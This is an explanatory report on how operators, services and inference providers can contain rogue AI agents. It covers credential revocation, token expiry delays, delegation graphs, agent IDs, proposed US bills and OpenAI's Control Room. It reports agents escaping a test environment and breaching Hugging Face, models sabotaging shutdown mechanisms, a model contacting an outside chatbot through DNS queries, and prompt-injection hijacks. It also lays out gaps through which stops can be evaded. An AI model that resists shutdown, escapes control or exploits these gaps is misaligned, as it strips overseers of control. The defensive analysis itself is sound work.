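# Containing rogue AI agents: revoking credentials, halting compute or blocking networks

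## What a rogue agent depends on, and what it means to contain it

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and other software carries them out. For example, an agent asked about a broken pump can look up the maintenance record, pick a supplier and order the replacement part, whereas a chatbot would only describe the part. An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and is answerable for it. A *rogue agent* is one that takes significant actions its operator did not authorise, whatever the cause. *Containment* means ending the agent's ability to cause further harm, even if copies of it still exist. How to contain rogue agents became an urgent question in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share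 AI models.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, thinks the idea of a kill switch, common to most public discussion of rogue agents, is misleading. An escalator stops when someone presses its one red button, but an agent's activity runs through machines that belong to several companies, and stopping it at one may leave it running at another. Knowing what an agent is made of helps show where it could be stopped.

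### From model output to effect

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat an agent as a machine-learning model plus the supporting software that gives it memory and other basic functions. It acts by issuing commands to tools, typically APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. The supporting software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts, and that carries out the chosen actions, is the *harness*. Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent and a pump fails. One order then goes through these steps:

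1. The harness puts together the task, the record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns text. Part of that text is a structured request: the name of a tool ("place order"), a part number, a quantity, an address.
3. The harness reads the request, applies any rules the operator wrote into it, and fetches the *credential* for the supplier's site. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do, such as an API key, a token or a certificate.
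4. The host machine, where the harness runs as an ordinary process, opens a network connection to the supplier's server and sends the order with the credential attached.
5. The supplier's server checks the credential, books the order and returns a confirmation.
6. The harness adds the confirmation to the record and goes back to step 1.

Until step 4, nothing has happened outside the agent's own machinery. Perez argues from this that output in which a model refuses to shut down has no effect unless the harness executes it. The harness is conventional software, and it will stop "whatever the model produces" if someone revokes its credential, closes its account or cuts its connection. The argument is sound as long as someone other than the agent controls the credential, the account and the connection. An agent with command-line access may be able to start a second copy of its harness or create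 a new key, which would make the operator's list of things to switch off out of date. Perez accepts that a stop has to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around.

### Four places to break the chain

A service can break the chain at step 5 by refusing the credential. *Revocation* means declaring a credential invalid before it expires, so that services which check it refuse the holder. The model still produces requests and the harness still sends them, but those services reject them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal and technical machinery to govern agents' delegated authority, extends revocation to copies of the agent that present the same credential and to every credential derived from it, including those the agent gave to sub-agents. In both cases, revocation works only if the service has received notice of it and checks the credential.

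The *inference provider*, the company that runs the model on its own machines and returns outputs through an API, can break the chain between steps 1 and 2 by closing the account. The harness then receives no further instructions, but the pump order already placed still stands, as does any job the agent scheduled earlier that can run without the model. Perez notes that a clean stop has to close every task already scheduled and every instruction already sent.

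A cloud host can switch off the machine that runs the harness, which ends the loop at whatever step it has reached. If the model runs on the same machine, it stops too. But the agent's credentials remain valid, so anyone else who has them can still use them.

A network operator can drop the traffic at step 4, or the traffic between the harness and the model at step 1. This leaves everything else intact, so the agent can still change files on its own host or on machines it reaches without crossing the blocked link.

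The operator may be able to do some or all of this from the inside. The four layers matter because an outside party may be able to act at each of them when the operator is asleep, slow or locked out. The list omits the harness because the operator controls it, or in the worst case the agent does. Three US federal agencies divided the layers differently in incident guidance published in October 2026, which told laboratories to monitor model, harness, host and network. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves out identities and tokens, "the layer through which a deployed agent actually acts". He has a commercial interest in the point, but step 5 supports it.

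It is less clear whether anyone has these ways of stopping an agent ready. Perez had two language models code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and resolved some of their disagreements himself. Among the incidents involving agentic systems, he found 35 in which a stop was possible but absent. In 30 of those, what was missing was the technical means to stop the system, rather than the authority to use it. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the figure is weak evidence about the kind of agent discussed here.

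### Error, hijacking and resistance

The definition of a rogue agent above is deliberately broad. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the federal guidance uses a narrower one, which excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked. A hijacked agent is just as much of a problem for whoever has to stop it, but the cause still matters because it changes what the agent does when someone tries to stop it.

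Most rogue behaviour is probably error. The security company Check Point considers over-eagerness much more common than attack, according to the Finnish trade outlet ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* ("The AI agent's kill switch is only a last resort"). An over-eager agent meets an obstacle and uses a tool it should not use, deletes files, or takes data from a source it has no permission to read. Perez describes a less obvious kind of error, in which an agent ends up breaking a rule through a series of individually sensible steps. He cites one study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. Revoking a key will usually end such an episode, but an agent that went wrong by working around obstacles may treat the revocation as another obstacle and look for a different key.

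A hijacked agent follows somebody else's instructions, usually because of prompt injection, where an attacker hides text in a web page or an email and the model treats it as a command. In a case that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Such an agent doesn't resist being contained, but the attacker might. If he has copied the agent's credentials, halting the host machine doesn't stop him, while revoking the credentials cuts off both him and the agent. If the malicious email is still in the inbox, restarting the agent causes the same problem again.

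An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with over a hundred thousand trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Those set-ups were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16 per cent, among the lowest of the motives tested. Perez's 1,213 incidents include two examples: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept inserting a political topic despite its operators' first corrections. Neither involved anything like an agent copying itself from server to server. The low count is only limited reassurance, since only about a tenth of the incidents involved agentic systems.

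For catastrophic cases, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control stops once something breaks the coupling that drives it, so automatic circuit-breakers suit it. An adversarial system adapts to each measure, so containing it calls for a planned series of escalating measures. The same distinction applies in smaller incidents. Revoking one of an erring agent's five credentials is a partial success, but if the agent is resisting, the revocation also alerts it while it still has four credentials to respond with.

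### Cannot act, does not run, cannot come back

People who say they have "stopped" an agent may mean that it can no longer act, that its process has ended, or that no copy can start again with working access. The first is containment as defined above. A contained agent may still be running and producing output, but nothing outside responds to it.

None of the three guarantees the others. The purchasing agent still runs after its supplier key is revoked. If its server is switched off instead, its keys still work, and a restart script could have it ordering pumps again within the minute. The TechRadar piece warns that killing a process is not enough while its tokens stay valid. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security company's AI Kill Switch takes separate steps to terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and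 cut off its access to the company network. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a test called the stand-down drill, which checks that after the order to stop, the agent can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything.

Preventing a return is the hardest of the three. Gruetzemacher allows a contained system to survive but also requires "threat neutralization" before anyone relaxes the containment, because otherwise the original conditions return. A capable adversary might leave dormant copies on other devices. More ordinary leftovers also matter, and TechRadar's list includes newly authorised third-party apps, published software packages, webhooks (addresses that a service calls automatically when something happens) and notes left for other agents. An agent may also sign up again under a new account or credential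 (*re-registration*).

### Four yardsticks

*Time to effect* is the delay between the order to stop an agent and the moment it can no longer act through a given layer. It excludes detection, which may take longer. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, describes a case that would be hard to detect. An agent authorised to read sales reports tries to open a sensitive strategy document. Agent and user both hold valid certificates, and a conventional access check allows the request. It looks odd only when compared with what this user normally works on. Mitiga's co-founder, Ariel Parnes, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Once someone knows, seconds can matter. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

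*Coverage* is the share of rogue agents, or of their actions, that a measure reaches. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, worried that isolating a single host may not be enough when an agent has access to many connected services. According to the Indian Express (2026), the same problem applies to whole AI systems, because they run across data centres in many countries and have backups designed to preserve the work through an outage.

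Those backups also affect *durability*, or how long a stop holds. Some stops are meant to be temporary. *Beyond Zero* sometimes lets an agent or user regain access by passing a further check, while in other cases the security team may first interview the user and a manager. Ending a stop through such a decision is different from having it end because a server rebooted.

*Selectivity* concerns how much else stops along with the agent. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, Perez writes, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That case involved no rogue agent, but a provider that cannot tell one rogue agent's calls from its other customers' traffic would face the same choice. Switching off hardware can be even less selective. Chan and colleagues point out that calls from different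 agent instances may share a chip, so switching it off would also stop unrelated work. The vendor JetStream claims much finer control. In Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), it says it can shut down one agent while the rest keep running, because each agent has its own access rights.

Even a stop that affects only the intended agent also ends that agent's useful work. It may leave a software migration half done, and Check Point warns that people learn to bypass safeguards that interrupt too readily. Check Point favors steering an erring agent toward a safe alternative. In its own research trials, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no safeguard. For a hijacked agent, Check Point still calls for an immediate, automatic halt.

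### Three agents to compare

The *hosted-model agent* is the manufacturer's purchasing agent. Its harness runs on the manufacturer's server, an inference provider runs its model, and the agent holds keys for a supplier, an email service and an accounting service.

The *rented-cloud agent* maintains code for a small software firm. It uses an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Both the model and the harness run on machines the firm rents from a cloud provider. The agent holds tokens for a code-hosting site and for the firm's cloud account, so it could in principle rent more machines.

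The *self-hosted agent* runs the same open-weight model on a server its operator owns. The server has an ordinary internet connection, and the agent has keys for an email account and a payment service. In a worse variant, the operator has lost control of the server to the agent.

| Who can act at each layer | Hosted-model agent | Rented-cloud agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services that check credentials | Supplier, email and accounting services | Code-hosting site, cloud account | Email and payment services |
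| Inference provider | The company running the model | Nobody | Nobody |
| Host | The manufacturer | The cloud provider | Whoever controls the server |
| Network | The manufacturer and its internet provider | The cloud provider and the carriers beyond it | The internet provider |

Only the first and last rows have outside parties ready in all three columns. The first row assumes that the agent gets in by presenting a credential, but an agent that exploits a software flaw in the service may never reach the check at step 5.

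## The case for revoking credentials at the services agents use

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent starts ordering the same pump every few minutes. The supplier sees the orders and the key that comes with them. It probably doesn't know which company runs the agent's model or where its harness is running, but it can still stop the orders by revoking the key.

The same approach works on the other two agents, even if the rented-cloud agent moves to a new machine every hour or nobody outside can switch off the self-hosted agent's server. Each service already decides whose requests to accept, so it needs no court order or help from the agent's operator. It may also be the first to see the damage, whereas an inference provider or cloud host would usually have to act on somebody else's report.

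A single revocation therefore blocks the agent only at the service that issues it. The supplier can't revoke the agent's email and accounting keys, which keep working until those services revoke them.

Revoking a credential affects everything that uses it, so it singles out one agent only if nothing else shares the credential. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) address the problem of people who face a malfunctioning AI system and don't know whom to contact to shut it down. They consider existing credentials too coarse to identify the system. An API token usually identifies a user or a device, and it doesn't show whether the agent at the supplier is the same one as the agent at the email service. A user account distinguishes one customer's AI systems from another's but doesn't distinguish among the systems that a single customer runs. If the manufacturer has ten agents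 ordering parts on one key, revoking the key stops all ten. Blocking the internet address that the orders come from could be even less precise, because all the manufacturer's software may share that address. The agent also escapes the block if it moves to another machine.

### Keys, access tokens and refresh tokens

The kind of credential determines whether revoking it blocks the next request. The simplest is an API key, a long random string that the service looks up in its records at each call. Deleting the record disables the key immediately, except on servers that keep a temporary copy (a *cache*) of recent lookup results. Many API keys have no expiry date, so a key that nobody remembers to revoke can work for years.

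Larger services therefore often use OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, reports that the community behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted way of connecting models to tools, has settled on OAuth as well. If the purchasing agent reaches the accounting service this way, access works as follows:

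1. An employee signs in to the accounting service's *authorization server*, the component that issues tokens, and approves what the agent may do.
2. The authorization server gives the harness an *access token*, which typically lasts minutes or hours, and often a *refresh token*, which may last for weeks.
3. The harness attaches the access token to every request.
4. The accounting service checks the token and carries out the request.
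5. When the access token expires, the harness sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token.

An administrator cuts the agent off by cancelling the refresh token, which makes step 5 fail from then on. Cancelling only the access token would achieve little, because the harness could get another. This matters most for agents that work for hours on their own. South points out that their tasks may outlast the first access token, so they need a way to renew it.

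### Why a revoked token can keep working

Cancelling the refresh token leaves the agent with its current access token. Whether that token still works depends on how the service performs the check in step 4.

Many services check access tokens offline. Each token is a short signed document that lists its holder, what the holder may do and when the token expires. The service verifies the signature with a public key it already has, without contacting the authorization server. This is quick and works even when the authorization server is down, but the service will accept a cancelled token until it expires.

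Other services check each token they receive with the authorization server. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every request requires an extra network call. Some services reduce these calls by caching the result, so a revoked token keeps working until the cache clears.

The large providers' documentation indicates how long the delays can last. Microsoft's documentation has long given 60 to 90 minutes as the default life of an access token from Entra, its identity service for businesses. Google Cloud's has given about two minutes as the usual time for a change in permissions to take effect, and seven minutes or more in some cases. On Amazon Web Services, software often works under a *role*, a set of permissions it takes on for a session of 15 minutes to 12 hours. Amazon's standard way to end sessions early is a rule that refuses every session of the role that began before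 a given moment. This also interrupts other software using the role, and the agent can start a new session unless the administrator also withdraws its right to take on the role.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a design for revoking authority that agents have passed to one another, gives a formula for how many actions an agent can take on out-of-date authority. It multiplies the agent's rate of action by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time the revocation notice takes to spread. If the notice takes one minute to spread, an agent that makes two calls a second on a 60-minute token could make 2 × 3,660 = 7,320 calls after the order to stop, compared with 720 on a five-minute token. Shorter tokens, however, increase the load on the authorization server and make every well-behaved agent depend on it more, since a ten-minute server failure would stop all agents on five-minute tokens.

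Two OpenID Foundation standards can shorten the delay by letting a service end an agent's session before its token expires. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one service notifies another of security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile specifies the events, such as the end of a session or a change of credentials. A service subscribes to notices from the organisation that issues the tokens it accepts. When an administrator revokes an agent's session, the issuer sends a signed message to each subscriber or holds it for the subscriber to collect. The subscriber then looks up the session and ends it.

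Microsoft runs a system on this principle, called Continuous Access Evaluation. According to its documentation, notices of some events may take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and software that can handle the notices can receive tokens lasting as long as 28 hours, because the system no longer relies on expiry to end access. This is a good trade as long as the notices arrive, but a lost notice could leave an agent with access for most of a day.

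Notices also go only to services that have subscribed. A company can arrange subscriptions for the software its employees use, but the pump supplier has probably never exchanged security notices with the manufacturer's email provider. South finds that OAuth suits agents working inside a single organisation's systems, with a person waiting for the result, and may fall short where agents cross organisational boundaries or run unattended. Rogue agents are likely to be hardest to cut off under those last two conditions.

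### Jobs already in the queue

Even if every service honours a revocation at once, the agent's work may continue, because the agent may have passed some of it on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example. An agent makes a reservation with a provider and queues a message asking a remote worker to complete the transaction. The person in charge then cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. The stop appears to have succeeded, but the worker still completes the transaction because the queue had already accepted the message.

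Revoking an agent's credential may not stop jobs it has already submitted, because a service may check authority when it accepts a job and not again when it carries the job out. The agent may also have used its token to obtain further credentials, which remain valid after the token is revoked. Cancellation doesn't close these gaps, because under both MCP and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) it is a request that the other side tries to honour, and the reply confirms only that the other side received or attempted it. Revoking every derived credential, as *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, would still not stop jobs that no longer need a credential. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which treats an agent as a proxy acting inside a user's account, covers this case by requiring that revocation also stop pending automated execution.

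Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for doing so:

1. A central ledger gives each grant of authority a version number. To stop an agent, the ledger retires the current number and issues nothing more under it.
2. Each service sets up a *fence* at the point where it would make an action final. The fence rejects anything that relies on the retired number, however long ago the service accepted the job.
3. Each service goes through everything that could still carry the old authority, including tasks, credentials, queued messages, timers, webhooks and reservations. It closes each item, records it as completed before the fence went up, or transfers it to another authority that is enough to justify it by itself.
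4. Each service signs a statement of the result, and a coordinator compares the statements. Every message that one service sent must match a message that another has dealt with. Otherwise a message in transit between two services could escape both of their lists.

The procedure ends with one of three answers: nothing can still act on the old authority, something can, or the evidence is insufficient. A service that doesn't reply in time counts as insufficient evidence.

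Seventeen scripted cases tested the design. In several of them, a worker process announced that it was ready to act, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. The action went through in both cases where cancellation was the only measure, and in the one case where the ledger had retired the authority but the service had no fence. When the authority was retired and the service had a fence, the service rejected the action in both cases. It also rejected the action after a restart, and when a process with out-of-date records attempted it.

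The test used no real provider, and its few scripted cases can't show how common late actions are or how quickly real services could put up fences. But it is convincing evidence of where the fault lies, because revoking the agent's authority centrally made no difference to a job already under way, while a check at the moment of action did.

The design is weak against a rogue agent because it covers only the services and credentials that someone has registered in advance. If a service offers no way to query it, fence it or get a receipt from it, the procedure can't confirm that the agent has stopped there. An agent that has gone wrong by accident will mostly have left its jobs on registered services, but one that is working around its restrictions may have opened an account that isn't in the register.

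### Which sub-agents should lose access

Revocation is also harder when agents share helpers. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise the same payments agent, which authorises a bookkeeping agent. If the company withdraws the scheduling agent's authorisation of the payments agent, and revocation automatically runs down the chain, the payments and bookkeeping agents both lose access, although the billing agent still needs them and is entitled to use them.

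Liu and colleagues define what ought to happen by drawing the delegations as a graph, *G*, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the company itself. If *reach(G)* is the set of agents with such a chain and *R* is the set of arrows that someone withdraws, the agents that should lose access are

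*reach(G) − reach(G without R)*.

An agent loses access if it had a chain before the withdrawal and has none afterwards. In the example, no agent loses access, because the chain through the billing agent remains.

The opposite mistake occurs when a chain crosses from one company to another and the company that starts the revocation can act only on its own records. The sub-agent at the other company then keeps its access even though its only source of authority has been revoked.

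Liu and colleagues tested how often simpler methods go wrong by simulating 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation in workflows on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Revoking everything further down the chain gave the right result in 35.7 per cent of cases. It wrongly cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases chosen because that agent had another valid source of authority. Revoking only within one company's own records was right in 49.0 per cent of cases, and failed in all 880 where the effect should have crossed a company boundary. Their own rule was right every time, but it was also the standard they used to judge the other methods.

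These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use because they come from 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers set up and ran 20 times each. But both mistakes follow from the shape of the graph, so they will occur wherever agents share helpers or delegate across companies.

The most useful result for containment is that withdrawing several delegations one by one can leave an agent with access it should have lost. If the payments agent itself goes rogue, the company has to withdraw both of the delegations that lead to it. If its software handles the two separately, the agent still has authority from the other source each time, so the software revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues sampled about 40,000 combined withdrawals on random graphs. In about 21 per cent of them, handling the delegations one by one left at least one agent with access it should have lost.

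VERA's prototype did the calculation for 2,000 agents in about two thousandths of a second and checked the signatures in less than half a second. Delivering the result to every service takes longer, and VERA leaves that to other systems. Its rule also depends only on where a sub-agent's authority comes from. A bookkeeping agent that keeps its access through an honest source may still be carrying out instructions from the rogue agent, and blocking those instructions requires something like Zhu and Wang's fences.

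### When the agent uses a person's key

This assumes that the agent has its own credential, and many agents don't. An employee may paste her own API key into the harness, or several programs may share one key because that was easiest to set up. South writes that agents often act "indistinguishably from users". An agent that operates a web browser may work inside a session that a person has already opened, which bypasses API controls. If such an agent goes rogue, the service has no separate credential to revoke, and its logs may show only the employee's name.

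Revocation can still stop the agent here, but it also cuts off the employee or the other programs. That makes people hesitate to revoke, and their delay may do more harm than the wait for any token to expire. The stop may also be brief, because the agent regains access if the employee signs in again while it is still running in her browser.

South proposes replacing impersonation with explicit delegation, in which an agent acts "on behalf of" a user. The agent proves what the user has allowed it to do and remains identifiable as separate from the user. A service can then block the agent from acting for a particular employee while that employee keeps working. *Delegation Rights* argues that users should also be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it works in. The technology for this is incomplete. South finds no popular protocol for an agent that serves a team whose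 members have different permissions. When an agent asks an MCP server to use a tool on another platform, the server often signs in by a custom method, so that platform may be unable to tell which agent made the request.

An agent with its own identity can also be removed more thoroughly. Revocation cancels a credential, while *de-provisioning* deletes the account and permissions from which the agent could obtain a new one. If a company only revokes the purchasing agent's tokens, the harness may request new ones. If it only deletes the account, an access token already issued may work for another hour. It makes sense to revoke first, because that is usually quicker, and then de-provision so that the stop lasts. South recommends that companies manage agents through the systems they already use for staff, including single sign-on and SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across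 many services from one directory. Deleting an agent from the directory could then close its accounts everywhere, as it can for an employee who leaves. This would cover only services connected to the directory, and the pump supplier probably isn't one of them.

### Agent IDs

An *agent ID* could extend this approach. It identifies one agent or agent instance, and services can check it, report on it and block it. Chan and colleagues propose attaching the ID to an *instance*, roughly a single session with one user, and compare it to an aircraft's tail number. Two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if one has received bad instructions or an attacker has hijacked it. The ID contains a unique string and may also include or link to information such as the company that deployed the system, the system's safety certificates and its earlier incidents.

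Such an ID would let the pump supplier block only the instance placing the repeated orders, even if the manufacturer's other agents use the same key, and would tell the supplier whom to contact. If the supplier shared the ID, the email and accounting services could look for the same agent on their own systems, which they can't do with the supplier's API key. IDs could also help with sub-agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user telling an AI system to run a personalised influence campaign, for which the system creates many instances, each aimed at one person. If each new instance's ID links back to the original, an investigator who finds one could trace the rest.

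None of this helps if IDs are easy to fake. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the service, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two fairly well. Preventing the third requires a reliable link between the ID and the output it accompanies. Chan and colleagues suggest drawing on the standards that record the origin of images and other content.

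Agents that present no ID are harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, partly because of the risks to privacy and security, and they want services to remain open to instances without one. A payment service, for example, might limit how many requests such instances can make. That seems a sensible way to start, but it lets a rogue agent get around a block on its ID by leaving the ID out and accepting slower service. An erring agent is unlikely to do this, since its harness attaches the ID automatically. Against an agent that resists being stopped, or an attacker who controls one, the block would work only at services that require an ID and make a new one hard to get.

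### Legislation on agent identity

Two proposals in the US Congress would give agent identity some official backing. The draft AI AGENT Act, as summarised by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission and require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. The bill is mainly about giving agents access to large online platforms. Removing a product from the registry might work as a kind of mass revocation, but it would affect every customer of that product, so it is a poor way to deal with one agent that has gone wrong.

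Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for keeping an inventory of the agents on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them, and allowing or revoking their access at any time, according to a press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The release says that federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into the way they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be voluntary for most other organisations, and NIST would have a year after enactment to produce them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). These provisions are more modest than Gottheimer's description of the bill. He said that it "puts a driver's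 license on every AI agent operating in this country" and would let organisations cut off an agent's access the second something looks wrong, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

An inventory would partly answer the objection about borrowed keys, because a hospital that knows which agents are on its network, and which credentials each one uses, can give them separate credentials before anything goes wrong. But the driver's licence comparison overstates what these standards would do. Police can check any car on a public road, whereas the standards concern agents on an organisation's own systems, and an outside service such as the pump supplier would not have to ask for identification. An inventory also would not make a revoked token expire any sooner.

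The bill's supporters include companies with a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, and Infoblox, which sells products built around the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for encouraging agent discovery methods that build on that system. Their support shows that parts of the industry want such standards, but it is not evidence that the standards would contain a rogue agent.

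*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (November 2026), still listed the Stop Rogue AI Act as a proposal. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

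## The case for cutting agents off at the inference provider

After the supplier revokes the purchasing agent's key, someone still has to cut off its access to the email service, the accounting service and any account the agent opened on its own. The agent relies on the same model to decide what to do at each of these services. If the inference provider stops processing the agent's requests, the agent can't make new decisions, whichever credentials it still holds.

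The provider can cut an agent off without knowing which services it uses. The cut-off works whether the agent enters a service with a credential or through a software flaw, because the agent still needs the model to choose its next step. It therefore covers accounts that nobody registered and break-ins that bypass the credential check, both of which revocation misses.

The case for cutting off inference is strongest for an agent that resists being stopped, because it needs model output to find a way around a revoked credential. Without new output, the harness is conventional software that can only carry out the instructions it has already received.

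The provider may also be well placed to notice trouble, because the harness sends the model the task and the record so far at every step. The agent's whole history therefore passes through the provider's systems, while the supplier sees only orders for pumps. Some business customers negotiate limits on what a provider may store, which weakens this advantage.

### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI has described one such cut-off, which it uses on its own research. In September 2026, one of its training runs took about two and a half hours to stop. On 9 November, the company announced a central system for tracking and stopping model workloads. According to its announcement, *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that draws output from a model, including agent training and testing. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

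The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes three parts. The *workload* is the job itself, such as a test of a model or an experiment in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The *inference engine* is the model running on its chips. The Control Room service keeps track of which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

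1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, which returns a job ID. Registration ties the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The code attaches the job ID to each request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. If it is, the model generates a response.
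4. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the job ID as stopped.
5. The job's code, which is still running, sends another request. The engine checks the ID again, Control Room denies authorisation, and the engine refuses the request.

Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas all model output passes through a few uniform code paths. If each experiment had to stop itself, the stop would fail wherever a researcher had left out the necessary lines or an agent had altered them.

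The 35-second delay is a maximum, which OpenAI attributes to caching. Because it handles so many requests, the system stores authorisations for a short time. In the worst case, an engine stores a permission just before the stop order arrives and keeps accepting requests until that permission expires. Services that cache their token checks make the same trade-off. A job that makes two requests a second could obtain up to 70 more responses in that time, and a large experiment could obtain thousands. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, which would presumably require either checking every request afresh or pushing stop orders to the engines immediately.

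Control Room is also *fail-closed*, meaning that if the service goes down, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. A rogue agent would therefore gain nothing by disabling Control Room, since it would lose access to its own model too. The drawback is that a fault in this one service can halt research across the company. A laboratory can probably tolerate that more easily than a provider whose customers include hospitals.

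Fail-closed design protects only the engines that consult Control Room. OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI has introduced Control Room, a system that stops an AI model in 35 seconds"). When OpenAI announced the system, fail-closed mode already applied to research on the most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to other research within days.

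### What a stopped job can still do

An agent cut off at the inference provider gets no more model output, but code it has already started can keep running. Suppose the agent has started a script that it wrote to copy files to an outside server every ten minutes. The script doesn't need the model, so the copying continues until somebody ends the process or cuts its connection. The agent's credentials also remain valid, and services may still carry out jobs it has queued.

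Control Room stops whole jobs, each of which may use several models and run many agents. That helps when all the agents in one experiment have gone wrong together. If agents in separate jobs are cooperating, somebody has to identify each job, which could be difficult. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* recounts that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels.

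The 35 seconds also start only when Control Room receives the order, so something else has to notice the problem first. The Insider reports that whenever OpenAI trains a frontier model, a second model monitors it and can order a stop itself. OpenAI says this monitor detected a September incident in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses.

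FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and urged the industry to concentrate on continuous, automated monitoring, while the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed switches under human control. Control Room suggests that the two positions are compatible. Monitoring produces only warnings unless it is paired with a switch, which would otherwise go unused until somebody noticed a problem.

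The evidence that Control Room works comes from OpenAI. CIOL points out that the company has not disclosed any independent test results, the number of jobs Control Room has stopped or a figure for false alerts. The mechanism is simple enough that the 35-second maximum is plausible in normal operation. Independent testing would be most useful for abnormal cases, such as an agent that attaches another job's ID to its requests or finds an engine that skips the check.

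### Blocking an account, an agent or a model

Control Room covers OpenAI's research but not its customers' agents. Raj reports that the company's external service is more centralised and already has tools for taking down a model deployment. Doing so would stop the manufacturer's purchasing agent, along with every other customer's agent that relied on that deployment.

A narrower measure is to ban the manufacturer's API account. The provider disables the account's keys, and the agent's next request fails. Requests from everything else on the account also fail, which might include the manufacturer's customer-service chatbot. If ten agents share a key, the provider may have to read their requests to tell them apart. Giving each agent its own key would mostly solve both problems, and it would also let the manufacturer disable one agent without waiting for the provider.

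Customers can also arrange an automatic cut-off. OpenAI introduced hard monthly spending limits for organisations and projects in July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. When tracked spending reaches the limit, the affected requests return an error. This would catch an agent stuck in an expensive loop. But the limit measures model use rather than harm, and the purchasing agent could order a great many pumps for a few dollars' worth of model output. The agent might also resume once the limit resets or somebody raises it, because the error carries the code 429, which by convention means "too many requests", and harnesses commonly respond by waiting and trying again.

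A company can block one agent more precisely at a *model gateway*, a server it runs that forwards all its agents' requests to the provider. The gateway holds the provider's key, so the agents don't need it. If the purchasing agent goes wrong, the company sets the gateway to refuse that agent's requests while still forwarding the rest. The first form of CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, from November 2026, works at the gateway.

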